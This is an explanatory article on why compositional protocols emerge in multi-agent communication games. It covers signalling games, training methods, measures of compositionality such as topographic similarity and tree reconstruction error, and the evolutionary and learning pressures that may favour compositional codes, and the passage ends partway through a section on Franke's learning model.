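# Why compositional protocols can emerge in multi-agent communication games when agents must generalise or have limited memory

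## What is a communication game, and when is a protocol compositional?

Emergent communication is the study of how agents with no common language develop one. Researchers give two or more agents a task that requires cooperation and symbols with no fixed meaning, reward them for succeeding together, and examine how they come to use the symbols. The agents may be people in a laboratory, small neural networks or, more recently, large language models. Their shared mapping from meanings to messages is their protocol, or emergent language. Such simulations began as a way to study the evolution of human language. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) date a surge of work in computer science to 2016–2018, when researchers turned to agents that learn by trial, error and reward.

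Human languages are compositional. Someone who knows the words "green" and "triangle", and that English puts adjectives before nouns, can understand "green triangle" without having met the phrase before. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) traces the usual definition of compositionality to Frege's principle that the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. When agents invent their own protocol, it only sometimes has meaningful parts of this kind, and researchers disagree about why.

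### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in his 1969 book *Convention*, which defends the idea that signs have their meanings by convention. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes a sender who observes the state of the world but can only produce signs, and a receiver who observes only the signs but can act. The result matters to both. The sender's rule maps states to signs, the receiver's rule maps signs to acts, and the two rules together determine which act follows which state. In Lewis's example from the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, and Paul Revere was to prepare accordingly.

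The opposite code would have worked just as well, which makes the code a convention in Lewis's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains such a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem that persists because nobody has reason to depart from it while others conform. The code is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its own rule alone.

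Useless codes can be equilibria too. If the sexton hung one lantern whatever he saw, Revere would do best to ignore it and make the best all-purpose preparation. While Revere ignored the lantern, the sexton would gain nothing by changing his signal. Other equilibria are partly informative, with separate signs for some states and one sign shared by several others. Lewis assumed rational players who know a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling without that knowledge, and, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain, so can reinforcement learning. Neural networks can therefore play the game too.

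### Referential and reconstruction games

Experimenters mostly use two versions of the game. In a referential game, the receiver must pick out the target the sender sees from a set of candidates; the other candidates are called distractors. Bailey and colleagues report versions with between zero and thousands of distractors. In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the target from the message alone.

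The objects in these games often differ in a few attributes, such as colour and shape. Each attribute has a fixed set of values, which might include red for colour and circle for shape. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) defines the reconstruction game with two functions. The sender *f* maps objects to messages, and the receiver *g* maps messages to objects. An object *s* is a list of values, one for each attribute, and a round succeeds if *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*.

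The choice of game affects how much a message has to convey. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained two networks on a referential game with photographs of 463 kinds of thing. Both agents saw the same two pictures, but only the sender knew which was the target, and it could send only one symbol. Both agents earned 1 if the receiver chose the target and 0 otherwise. One type of sender used only two of its 100 available symbols, yet the pair succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The two symbols corresponded roughly to living and non-living things, and this crude distinction was enough because the receiver only had to tell two pictures apart. In a reconstruction game, the message must convey more because the receiver has to recover every attribute.

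### One round between two untrained networks

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) uses a reconstruction game. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the target is a red circle. The sender's input is a row of six digits, 100 for red followed by 100 for circle. The sender is a recurrent network, which produces a sequence one step at a time while carrying an internal state forward. Its first layer turns the six digits into a starting state. From that state, the network computes a probability for each symbol in the vocabulary, draws one symbol at random according to those probabilities, and takes it as the next input. It repeats this until the message reaches its fixed length. Before training, the network's weights are random, so the message is close to arbitrary.

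The receiver is a second recurrent network with its own weights. It reads the message symbol by symbol and gets no other information about the target. From its final state, it computes two sets of probabilities, one over the colours and one over the shapes. The training program then computes a penalty. For a red circle, the penalty is small if the receiver gave "red" and "circle" high probability and large if it did not. The program adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce this penalty, without specifying what any symbol should mean.

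The receiver is trained like an ordinary neural network. The penalty varies smoothly with the receiver's weights, so the program can compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and shift the weights that way. The sender is harder to train because its messages are made of discrete symbols. A small change in the sender's weights usually leaves the message unchanged and occasionally switches it to a different one, and neither outcome provides a useful gradient.

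REINFORCE, a learning rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by using only the score. It makes messages that paid off more probable:

Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log p(m | s)

Here p(m | s) is the probability that a sender with weights θ sends message m for target s, R is the reward, η is the step size, and b is a baseline, often the running average of past rewards. Suppose the sender has three symbols, gives each a probability of one third for the red circle, and happens to send "a", and the receiver guesses right by chance. With R = 1, b = 0 and a step of 1 on the scores behind the probabilities, the chance of "a" for a red circle rises from 33 to 58 per cent. The receiver's update makes "red circle" a more likely answer to "a". For the next red circle, the sender is then more likely to send "a" and the receiver more likely to guess right, so a lucky guess becomes a convention.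 With a baseline above zero, failures also lower the probability of the message that was sent.

Gumbel-softmax, the main alternative, makes the choice of symbol smooth during training. In place of one symbol the sender emits a blend of all of them, with weights

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where pᵢ is the probability of symbol i, gᵢ is random noise of a particular form, and τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero the blend approaches a single symbol. Because the blend varies smoothly with the probabilities, the receiver's gradient can pass back through the message into the sender. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, preferred this method because an agent trained by REINFORCE leaves available information unused. Its drawback, Bailey and colleagues note, is that one can view the two agents as parts of a single large network,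 which suits a model of animal communication badly. Chaabouni and colleagues took a hybrid course, with ordinary gradients for the receiver and REINFORCE for the sender; in preliminary runs for an earlier paper, *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), that combination had converged fastest and most stably. Compositional protocols have appeared under both REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax, so the choice between them does not explain why such protocols arise.

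### Nine objects and three protocols

Three colours and three shapes make nine objects. Each message consists of two symbols from the vocabulary a, b, c. The table gives three protocols that agents could adopt.

| Object | Holistic | Compositional | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ac | aa | aa |
| red square | ba | ab | aa |
| red triangle | cb | ac | aa |
| green circle | ca | ba | aa |
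| green square | ab | bb | aa |
| green triangle | bb | bc | aa |
| blue circle | bc | ca | aa |
| blue square | cc | cb | aa |
| blue triangle | aa | cc | aa |

In the compositional protocol, the first symbol gives the colour (a for red, b for green, c for blue) and the second gives the shape (a for circle, b for square, c for triangle). The meaning of a message follows from its parts and their order. The holistic protocol gives each object its own message, but no symbol in either position consistently stands for one colour or shape. The meaning of a message therefore has to be looked up and can't be worked out from its symbols. Gilberti and colleagues compare such a code to a memorised "hash function". A degenerate protocol uses the same message for many meanings, and the one here uses it for all nine. A milder degenerate protocol would mark colour and ignore shape.

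The holistic and compositional columns contain the same nine messages. Only their pairing with objects differs, so you couldn't tell from the messages alone which protocol the agents were using. Planer and Godfrey-Smith make the same point about binary numerals. If someone shuffled which numeral stood for which number, the numerals would still share their 1s and 0s, but the system would lose its syntax because there would be no principle for working out a numeral's meaning from its parts.

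A protocol can be compositional without being as tidy as the one in the table. Several symbols together may mark one value, or one part may split another, as in English "sang", where the vowel marks the tense inside the frame "s–ng". Real protocols also fall between the table's columns, so compositionality is a matter of degree and has to be measured.

In a reconstruction game with all nine objects equally common, the degenerate protocol succeeds one time in nine and the colour-only protocol one time in three. Success rates are higher in a referential game with a single random distractor, where the degenerate protocol succeeds half the time and the colour-only protocol seven times in eight. The holistic and compositional protocols succeed every time in both games. Reward on familiar objects can therefore drive agents away from degenerate protocols, but it doesn't favour compositional protocols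 over holistic ones.

There are 362,880 ways to pair nine messages with nine objects one to one. Only 72 of them, or one in 5,040, use one position for colour and the other for shape. If learning were equally likely to produce any successful protocol, it would rarely produce a compositional one. For agents to find one regularly, something besides success on these nine objects would have to make compositional protocols more likely.

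### New combinations and channel capacity

The difference between the two protocols shows when the agents meet objects they have not practised on. Suppose an experimenter trains them on six of the nine objects and keeps back the red triangle, the green square and the blue circle. Training still includes every colour and every shape, but not these three held-out combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues tested their networks this way, training them on 90 per cent of the possible objects and testing them on the other 10 per cent.

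With the compositional protocol, the sender can describe the blue circle as "ca" because it has already used "c" for blue and "a" for circle, and the receiver can decode the message. With the holistic protocol, the six memorised entries don't cover the other three objects. Eliminating the used messages leaves three for these objects, but there are six ways to pair them. If sender and receiver each picked a pairing at random, they would agree on one of the three objects on average. This comparison treats a holistic protocol as a pure lookup table. A trained network may have learned regularities that a human reader cannot see in its messages, so experiments are needed to determine whether an untidy code fails on new combinations.

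Channel capacity, the number of distinct messages available, also limits which protocols are possible. It equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length, here 3² = 9, exactly one message per object. If messages have only one symbol, the capacity falls to three and some degeneracy is unavoidable. Expanding the vocabulary to nine symbols restores the capacity to nine, but one-symbol messages have no parts, so every successful protocol is holistic. With the original three-symbol vocabulary and three symbols per message, the capacity is 27, and the number of ways to give the nine objects different messages rises to about 1.7 trillion. Experiments often allow far more spare capacity. One setting used by Chaabouni and colleagues had 10,000 objects, from two attributes with 100 values each, and a million possible messages.

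### Two proposed explanations

Researchers have proposed two kinds of pressure that could favour compositional protocols. Generalisation pressure is anything in the task or in learning that rewards success on new combinations. On this account, agents build messages from parts because they must describe objects such as the held-out blue circle. Memory pressure is any limit on what agents can store or learn that makes it difficult to have a separate name for every object. On this account, agents build messages from parts because three colour symbols, three shape symbols and a rule of order take less memory than nine unrelated names. The explanations are compatible, and a single experiment can apply both pressures at once.

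## How is compositionality measured?

Researchers measure how compositional a protocol is by looking for a relation between objects' attributes and the messages the sender uses for them. They disagree about which relation matters, and a protocol can score near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

### Topographic similarity

The most popular measure rests on the expectation that, in a compositional language, similar objects have similar messages. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed it in 2006 in work on simulated language evolution. Bailey and colleagues list 35 studies of neural agents, of which 26 use it. Topographic similarity, or topsim, takes every pair of objects x and y, with messages m(x) and m(y), and correlates two distances:

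topsim = corr( d(x, y), e(m(x), m(y)) )

Here d is the distance between the objects, usually the number of attributes on which they differ. The distance between their messages, e, is usually the edit distance, which is the smallest number of symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one message into the other. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the ranks of the distances and ranges from −1 to 1.

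For the nine coloured shapes from the previous section, the compositional protocol scores 1 and the holistic one scores −0.56. Random pairings of the nine messages with the nine objects average zero. The degenerate protocol has no score because its messages are all the same, and a correlation is undefined unless both variables vary.

A smaller example shows how the measure is calculated and a serious limitation of it. Suppose there are four objects, each with two attributes that can be 0 or 1: 00, 01, 10 and 11. One sender copies the attributes into its message. A second sender uses its first symbol for attribute one, and its second symbol is 1 if the attributes differ and 0 if they match. Its messages for 00 and 01 are therefore the same as the first sender's, but 10 becomes 11 and 11 becomes 10. The table gives the distances for all six pairs of objects.

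| Pair of objects | Distance between objects | Between messages, copying code | Between messages, comparing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column has four 1s and two 2s, so the mean is 4/3. Each 1 is 1/3 below the mean and each 2 is 2/3 above it. Because the columns have the same spread, the correlation is the sum of the products of these deviations divided by the sum of their squares, which is 4 × 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 = 4/3. For the copying code, the products also add up to 4/3, so the score is 1. For the comparing code, two rows pair a 1 with a 1 and contribute 1/9 each, while four rows pair a 1 with a 2 and contribute −2/9 each. These add up to −2/3, so the score is −0.5. Ranks give the same results because each column has only two distinct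 values.

Yet the comparing code follows an exact rule. A receiver can read attribute one from the first symbol, then keep that value for attribute two if the second symbol is 0 and flip it if the second symbol is 1. The low score comes from our choice of attributes. If we had described the objects by "attribute one" and "same or different", the second sender would be the one that copies each attribute into a symbol, and it would score 1. A protocol is compositional relative to some list of features, and topsim is calculated from the experimenter's list without testing that choice.

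With only four objects and four messages, every one-to-one code also follows a rule. There are 24 such codes, and in each of them every symbol marks attribute one, attribute two or whether the two differ. Eight of these codes score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5. Researchers need more objects, or some limit on which rules count, to tell a rule-based code from an arbitrary one.

### One symbol for one attribute

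Topsim does not distinguish between the ways messages can come to resemble each other, so Chaabouni and colleagues used information theory to build two measures of particular strategies. The entropy H of a symbol is the uncertainty about it in bits, so a symbol that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I between a symbol and an attribute is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

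Positional disentanglement, or posdis, measures how far each position in a message carries information about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a) − I(sⱼ; a′) ] / H(sⱼ)

L is the message length and sⱼ is the symbol in position j. For each position, a is the attribute that shares the most information with the symbol, and a′ is the attribute that shares the second most. The calculation skips positions whose symbol never changes.

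In the copying code, each position has an entropy of 1 bit and shares 1 bit of information with the attribute it copies and 0 bits with the other, so both positions score (1 − 0)/1 = 1. In the comparing code, the first position also scores 1. The second shares no information with either attribute alone, because knowing one attribute's value leaves the two attributes equally likely to match or differ. It therefore scores (0 − 0)/1 = 0, and the code's average score is 0.5.

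A high posdis doesn't guarantee that messages convey every attribute. If a sender names the nine coloured shapes "aa" for anything red, "bb" for anything green and "cc" for anything blue, both positions depend on colour alone and the protocol scores a perfect 1, even though its messages don't convey shape. Researchers therefore need to consider the score alongside the agents' success in the game.

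Posdis also assumes that position matters. In "cats and dogs" the nouns can change places without changing the meaning. For codes of that sort Chaabouni and colleagues defined bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, which ignores order and uses nⱼ, the number of times symbol j occurs in the message:

bosdis = (1/V) Σⱼ [ I(nⱼ; a) − I(nⱼ; a′) ] / H(nⱼ)

V is the size of the vocabulary. Bosdis fails to detect compositionality in codes that reuse the same symbols in different positions. The copying code scores 0 because a single 1 in the message could belong to either attribute. The comparing code scores 0.33, higher than the copying code, even though readers would call the copying code the compositional one.

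Chaabouni and colleagues showed how these measures can disagree, using three miniature languages for two attributes with four values each. The first language uses two symbols jointly for one attribute and a third symbol for the other, and scores 1 on posdis but 0.82 on topsim. The other two languages both score 0.75 on topsim, but one scores 0.79 on posdis and 0.13 on bosdis, while the other scores 0.43 on posdis and 1 on bosdis. In the languages that their trained networks developed, the correlation between topsim and posdis was only 0.08. Topsim and bosdis also tended to fall as channel capacity rose, so comparing scores between experiments with different vocabulary sizes or message lengths is risky.

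Residual entropy, which Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, introduced, allows several positions to work together. Their agents had only two symbols, so an attribute with ten values needed at least four positions. The measure divides the positions into separate groups, one for each attribute, and asks how much uncertainty about attribute aᵢ remains for someone who has read only its group, m[pᵢ]:

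re = min over groupings p of (1/N) Σᵢ H(aᵢ | m[pᵢ]) / H(aᵢ)

N is the number of attributes. The scale is inverted, with 0 for a compositional code and 1 for a code whose groups of positions give no information about the attributes. The copying code scores 0. In the comparing code, the first position determines attribute one, but the second position alone gives no information about attribute two. No other grouping gives a lower score, so the code scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The colour-only code, which got a misleadingly high posdis score, also scores 0.5, because no group of positions reveals the shape.

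The separate groups are also the measure's weakness, because the score worsens wherever one symbol helps to convey two attributes. The search can also take a lot of computation, since six attributes and 24 positions allow about 5 × 10¹⁸ groupings. Bailey and colleagues describe a shortcut that assigns each position to the attribute it is most informative about.

### Rebuilding the messages from parts

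Tree reconstruction error starts from the definition of compositionality itself. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed building the best compositional imitation of a protocol and measuring how far the real messages depart from it. The analyst first chooses a distance δ between messages and a composition function ∗, a rule that combines two parts into a whole. Each basic value, such as red or circle, receives a list of numbers η as its "word", and the imitation f̂ of a red circle is η(red) ∗ η(circle). A program then adjusts the words to make the imitation as close as it can to the sender's actual messages f:

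TRE = min over η of (1/n) Σᵢ δ( f(xᵢ), f̂(xᵢ) )

A perfect score is 0. The word "tree" refers to objects whose parts nest, such as a scene with a green square and a blue triangle. Plain addition gives this scene the same sum as one with a green triangle and a blue square, since both are green + square + blue + triangle. Andreas therefore used a rule that multiplies each part by its own learned matrix before adding.

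The measured error depends on the composition rule. If each symbol in the two-attribute codes is written as a pair of numbers (1 0 for the symbol 0 and 0 1 for the symbol 1) and the rule is addition, the copying code has no error. In the comparing code, the first number for the second symbol should be 1 for objects 00 and 11, and 0 for 01 and 10. But under addition, the numbers for 00 and 11 must have the same total as those for 01 and 10, because both totals add up the same four words. The target totals are 2 and 0, so the errors must add up to at least 2. The second number adds the same amount of error, which makes a total of 4, or an average of 1 over the four objects. If the rule can compare its two parts, the error drops to 0.

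Andreas proved that if every object has its own description, the analyst can find a composition rule that gives any protocol a perfect score, even a holistic one. The rule defines the composition of each description's parts as whatever message the sender uses for that object. The measure is therefore informative only if the analyst commits in advance to a limited class of rules.

The measure partly agrees with human judgement. Andreas applied it to a language model's numerical representations of English word pairs and found a modest correlation (−0.34) between the errors and human ratings of how compositional each pair is. At the extremes, "application form" and "polo shirt" had low errors and "nest egg" and "lip service" had high ones, as expected. In communication games, however, degenerate protocols can also get low errors, because a sender that repeats one message is easy to imitate.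 Largely for this reason, among 100 sender–receiver pairs that Andreas trained, those with lower error tended to earn less reward.

### Accuracy on held-out combinations

Many researchers also test whether agents can communicate about held-out combinations, and some have treated success as proof of compositionality. Accuracy on these combinations depends on both agents, whereas the measures above are calculated from a table of objects and messages. Suppose two receivers have learned the compositional protocol for six of the nine coloured shapes. One has memorised the six messages and can't decode the message for a held-out object, such as a blue circle. The other has learned what each symbol means and can decode it. Topsim, posdis and the other measures are identical for both receivers because the protocol is the same, even though accuracy on new objects is zero for the first and perfect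 for the second.

Held-out accuracy also depends on which objects the experimenter held out, how many objects the agents trained on and which regularities their networks learn easily. Chaabouni and colleagues found protocols that generalised well but scored low on all three of their measures of compositionality. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that agents can handle new combinations, but not how they do it.

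### Synonyms and free word order

A compositional language can still score low. English is compositional, yet "the sofa is small" and "it's little, that couch" mean nearly the same and share few words. Bailey and colleagues point out that synonyms and free word order lower topsim, while words with several meanings lower any score based on the assumption of one symbol per concept.

A third code for the four objects uses a and b for the two values of attribute one, and x and y for those of attribute two. The sender puts attribute one first unless attribute two is y, in which case it puts y first. The messages are therefore ax, ya, bx and yb. Anyone who knows the four symbols can understand every message, but the reordering cuts topsim from 1 to 0.5.

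| Code for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis | Residual entropy (0 is best) | Tree reconstruction error with addition (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing: 00, 01, 11, 10 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reordering: ax, ya, bx, yb | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, argue that neural agents' languages are straightforwardly compositional, but that the usual measures fail to detect this because the languages contain the kind of variation found in human languages. They introduced four measures of variation and tracked them through training. Early on, the amount of variation was related to how well a language generalised. This relation later disappeared, which they attribute to the languages having become regular enough to generalise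 despite the remaining variation.

If they are right, much of the evidence for "generalisation without compositionality" is an artefact of the measures used. However, their reading widens what counts as compositional, and Andreas's proof shows that a broad enough definition excludes nothing. Measuring the variation directly helps, because the data could then contradict the claim that a language is "compositional, but with synonyms".

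### Beyond joining meanings

In nearly all these games, the parts of a message combine in the simplest way. "Blue circle" means anything that is both blue and a circle, which is the overlap of two sets. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld called this trivial compositionality in 2020. Richer kinds need another operation. "Good" picks out a different quality in a cook than in a climber, so "good cook" isn't the overlap of good things and cooks. "Not" is better described as a function than as a set, since it can take the set of circles and return everything else. Steinert-Threlkeld also built a model in which function-like signals evolve.

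Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested whether the standard measures can detect languages that are compositional in non-trivial ways. They wrote nine protocols by hand, most of them for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. One was trivially compositional, two (one holistic and one random) were not compositional, and the other six were meant to be non-trivially compositional. In one of these six, a circle was described as "not a box". In another, the same symbol meant blue in first place and square in second. A third mentioned only the attributes that the situation called for. A fourth treated colours and shapes as numbers, and its two symbols gave their difference and their sum, so each symbol depended on both attributes.

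Korbak and colleagues applied seven measures: topsim, posdis, bosdis, tree reconstruction error, the accuracy of a newly trained receiver on held-out objects, and two scores for how consistently symbols go with concepts. Nearly all gave the trivial protocol a high score and the holistic and random ones low scores. Most also gave the richer protocols low scores, apart from simple cases such as negation and word order. Only tree reconstruction error detected compositionality in all six richer protocols. The new receiver did poorly on several of these protocols, but Korbak and colleagues suggest this may be due to the receiver's limits.

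Tree reconstruction error needed a suitable composition function to work. Addition and the matrix rule worked about equally well. When Korbak and colleagues let a small neural network learn the rule, the network fitted even the random and holistic protocols, as we would expect from Andreas's proof.

Their group of six also mixes protocols that use unusual features with protocols that combine their parts in unusual ways. The protocol of differences and sums is the first kind. It is trivial by the set definition, because its first symbol names the objects with a certain difference, its second names those with a certain sum, and the message names the overlap. Negation is the second kind. A low topsim doesn't show which kind the agents have developed.

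To compute tree reconstruction error, a researcher fixes the rule for combining words and then searches for the best word meanings under that rule. Carcassi (2026), in *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics*, lets the word meanings and the rule evolve together, under pressure to be both simple and accurate. He studies words such as "every", "some" and "no". To judge whether "every dog barks" is true, we can ignore all barkers that aren't dogs. Linguists call this property conservativity and have found it in the quantity words of languages across the world.

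A language could build the restriction to dogs into each quantity word separately, or put it once into the rule for combining words, which would then narrow the barkers down to barking dogs before any quantity word applies. With the restriction in the rule, "some" only has to mean "more than zero", "no" means "zero", and "every" means "as many as there are dogs". In Carcassi's model, the languages with the best balance of simplicity and accuracy put the restriction in the rule, where one small addition serves every quantity word. The model assumes that language is compositional and compares the forms this could take, so it doesn't explain why agents would begin to combine symbols. It does show that the meaning of a part can't be determined without knowing what the rule contributes, which topsim and the disentanglement scores don't take into account.

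### Which measure to use

Bailey and colleagues consider tree reconstruction error the most direct and reliable measure where researchers can use it. To do so, they must know which concepts each object contains and the order in which these combine, and there is no agreement on either for photographs. The survey therefore recommends settling on topsim and held-out accuracy, the only two measures that have proved usable when the underlying concepts are uncertain.

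Even then, topsim needs some substitute for the missing attributes. Two studies used distances between a separately trained vision network's numerical representations of images, and in both, topsim predicted generalisation poorly. Bailey and colleagues think the agents' own internal representations would work better.

They also want topsim to become a family of measures with different distances, such as Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of symbols in two messages and ignores their order. With Jaccard distance, topsim rises from 0.5 to 1 on the reordering code, but it falls from 1 to 0 on the copying code because 01 and 10 contain the same symbols. *Concept-Best-Matching (2024)* argues that the usual scores are as opaque as the protocols they describe. It instead pairs each symbol with the human concept that fits it best, so that a researcher can see which concepts the agents have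 named and where the match fails.

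## Why would a need to describe new combinations favour compositional protocols?

Unlike a holistic protocol, a compositional protocol gives agents a message for a combination they have not practised on, such as the held-out blue circle. Agents that keep meeting new combinations will therefore succeed more often with the compositional one, so any process that rewards success should lead them towards it.

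Each step of this argument relies on an assumption. If agents with a holistic protocol get feedback, they can settle on a name for a new object after a failure, so each new object may take only a round or two. And some agents generalise without a recognisably compositional protocol, as Chaabouni and colleagues' networks did, although *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) argues that some conclusions of this kind are too strong.

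### Which examples show what the parts mean?

The compositional protocol helps only if both agents know what each symbol means, and some sets of examples leave this ambiguous. With 10 colours and 10 shapes there are 100 combinations, but ten objects are enough to show every value once: a red circle, a green square, a blue triangle and so on. A new receiver might learn an existing protocol from these ten alone, with the messages "aa", "bb", "cc" and so on up to "jj". Each colour appears with only one shape, so the receiver can't tell whether the first symbol stands for the colour or the shape. Both readings fit all ten examples, but they assign different messages to every other object. A red square is "ab" if colour comes first and "ba" if shape comes first.

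One such object is enough if the receiver already assumes that one position is for colour and the other for shape, but a receiver with weaker assumptions needs to see a greater variety of objects.

| What the learner assumes | Objects that are enough | A suitable set |
|---|---|---|
| One position marks colour and the other marks shape | 11 | Ten showing every value once, plus one that mixes them |
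| Each message has one colour word and one shape word, in any order, and all 20 words differ | 15 | The same ten, plus five that each mix two of them |
| Changing the shape alters the message in the same way for every colour | 19 | Every shape in red, and a circle in every other colour |
| Nothing about parts | 100 | Every object |

In the second row, the messages for the red circle and the green square contain four words in total. If the message for the red square shares one word with each, the word shared with the red circle must mean "red" and the word shared with the green square must mean "square". The remaining two words must mean "circle" and "green". One mixed object is enough to work out the words for two of the ten original pairs, and five are enough for all ten. In the third row, the learner can work out the message for a blue square by comparing the messages for a red square and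 a red circle, then making the same change to the message for a blue circle.

These sets are well chosen. Twenty objects drawn at random would miss about two of the 20 values on average, though 50 would nearly always include them all. Varied examples remove ambiguity only if the learner already expects parts to recur. A learner that treats every object as unrelated to the rest would have to see all 100.

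### A pressure or only a test?

Held-out combinations can measure generalisation, but they can't have pushed the agents towards a compositional protocol, because they never appear during training. Under REINFORCE, for example, every change to the sender's weights depends on the reward for an object it has just described. If the agents do well on held-out combinations, the cause must be the training objects or how the agents learn.

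Novelty acts as a pressure only if new combinations keep appearing in rounds that count. In a small, fixed world they soon run out. If a program draws objects at random from the 100, the chance that the next one is new is 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there are 10,000 objects, and the chance is still 37 per cent after 10,000 rounds. A very large world can therefore supply new combinations for as long as training lasts.

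Even a steady supply of new combinations favours compositional protocols only if success on one combination affects what happens with the next. If an agent stores a separate entry for each object, a lucky guess about a blue circle strengthens only the entry for blue circles, and the agent is no better prepared for the next new object. Theorists have proposed two ways for success to carry over. Natural selection can favour individuals whose whole system of signals works better, or learning can spread from one object to similar ones. People can also expect new combinations and plan for them.

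### Natural selection and a threshold for combining signals

In 2000 Martin Nowak, Joshua Plotkin and Vincent Jansen published a model in which natural selection chooses between separate signals for whole events and signals made of parts. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, give the derivation. Everyone is born knowing no words and picks them up from others, so words spread through the population much as an infection does. If x is the share of people who know a word, then

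dx/dt = −x + R x(1 − x), where R = bqφ

The term −x accounts for the deaths of people who know the word, and the other term accounts for people who learn it by meeting someone who knows it. b is the number of chances to learn a word in a lifetime, q is the probability of remembering a word after one chance, and φ is how often the word comes up. R is the average number of people who learn the word from one person who knows it. The word survives only if R is above 1, in which case the share of people who know it settles at 1 − 1/R.

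The original model describes events that combine an object and an action, such as a lion running, but colours and shapes work in the same way. Suppose all 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes are equally common. A separate signal for each combination is relevant one time in 100, so it survives only if bq is above 100. A colour word is relevant one time in ten. Plotkin and Nowak assume that people learn either the colour word or the shape word each time, which halves the chance of learning each one, so the words survive if bqₛ is above 20. The probability qₛ of remembering a word that combines with others is probably a little lower than q, because the learner must also remember how the word relates to the rest.

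People who understand each other have more offspring in the model, so selection favours the system in which two random people are more likely to both know the words they need. If bq and bqₛ are both 1,000, R is 10 for separate signals and 90 per cent of people know any given signal, so two people share it 81 per cent of the time. With colour and shape words, they share both words they need 94 per cent of the time. If only ten combinations ever occur, each colour having its own shape, each separate signal comes up ten times as often and two people share it 98 per cent of the time. Colour and shape words remain at 94 per cent, so selection then favours separate signals.

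With n colours, n shapes and a fraction p of the combinations occurring, combined signals win if

n > 3q / (p qₛ)

The product np is the number of shapes in which an average colour occurs. If both kinds of word are equally easy to remember, np must be greater than three for words that combine to have an advantage. The nine coloured shapes used earlier are exactly at this threshold, so neither system has an advantage there. In the world of 10 colours and 10 shapes, more than 30 of the 100 combinations have to occur. If words that combine are only half as easy to remember, more than 60 have to occur.

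Separate signals can work better in an even smaller world. Stumpf, in *Language's place in nature*, considers a lion and a zebra that can each run or sleep. Separate signals for these four events require four words. Two nouns and two verbs also make four words, but people then need two words to describe each event instead of one.

The formula for the threshold contains no term for new events. The combined system would keep its advantage even if everyone had heard every combination, because each of its words comes up more often and so spreads more easily. Limited learning therefore matters as much in the model as novelty does. Combined signals also let people discuss combinations they have never heard described, a benefit Plotkin and Nowak stress. With bqₛ words in all, a population can form up to (bqₛ)²/4 two-word sentences, which may be far more than anyone hears in a lifetime.

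It also compares two finished systems and doesn't explain how people who use separate signals would begin to break them into parts. Fontanari and Perlovsky (2007), in *Evolving Compositionality in Evolutionary Language Games*, argue that the standard evolutionary language game can't explain how compositional codes emerge. With a fixed set of objects, as in the example of the nine coloured shapes, success alone doesn't favour a compositional code over a holistic one. In *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World* (2016), Steinert-Threlkeld gave simple agents a rudimentary form of compositional signalling and found that it helped them learn to communicate when the world was complex. This supports the idea that the benefit grows with the number of things to discuss, but the agents didn't have to invent compositional signalling themselves.

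### Learning that spreads to similar meanings

Michael Franke (2016) looked for a small change to individual learning that would produce compositional behaviour. In the usual model, the sender has an urn for each object and chooses a message by drawing a ball labelled with one. After a success, it adds another ball with the same message to that urn. The receiver learns in the same way, with an urn for each message and balls labelled with possible acts. Because each object has its own urn, nothing the sender learns about red circles affects what it sends for red triangles.

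*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) explains that in Franke's model, a success also strengthens similar pairings, though by a smaller amount. A simplified version with three colours, three shapes and two-symbol messages shows how this can lead to reuse. Each success adds one ball as usual, and also adds half a ball for every pairing in which the object shares one attribute with the original object and the message shares one symbol, in the same position, with the original message.

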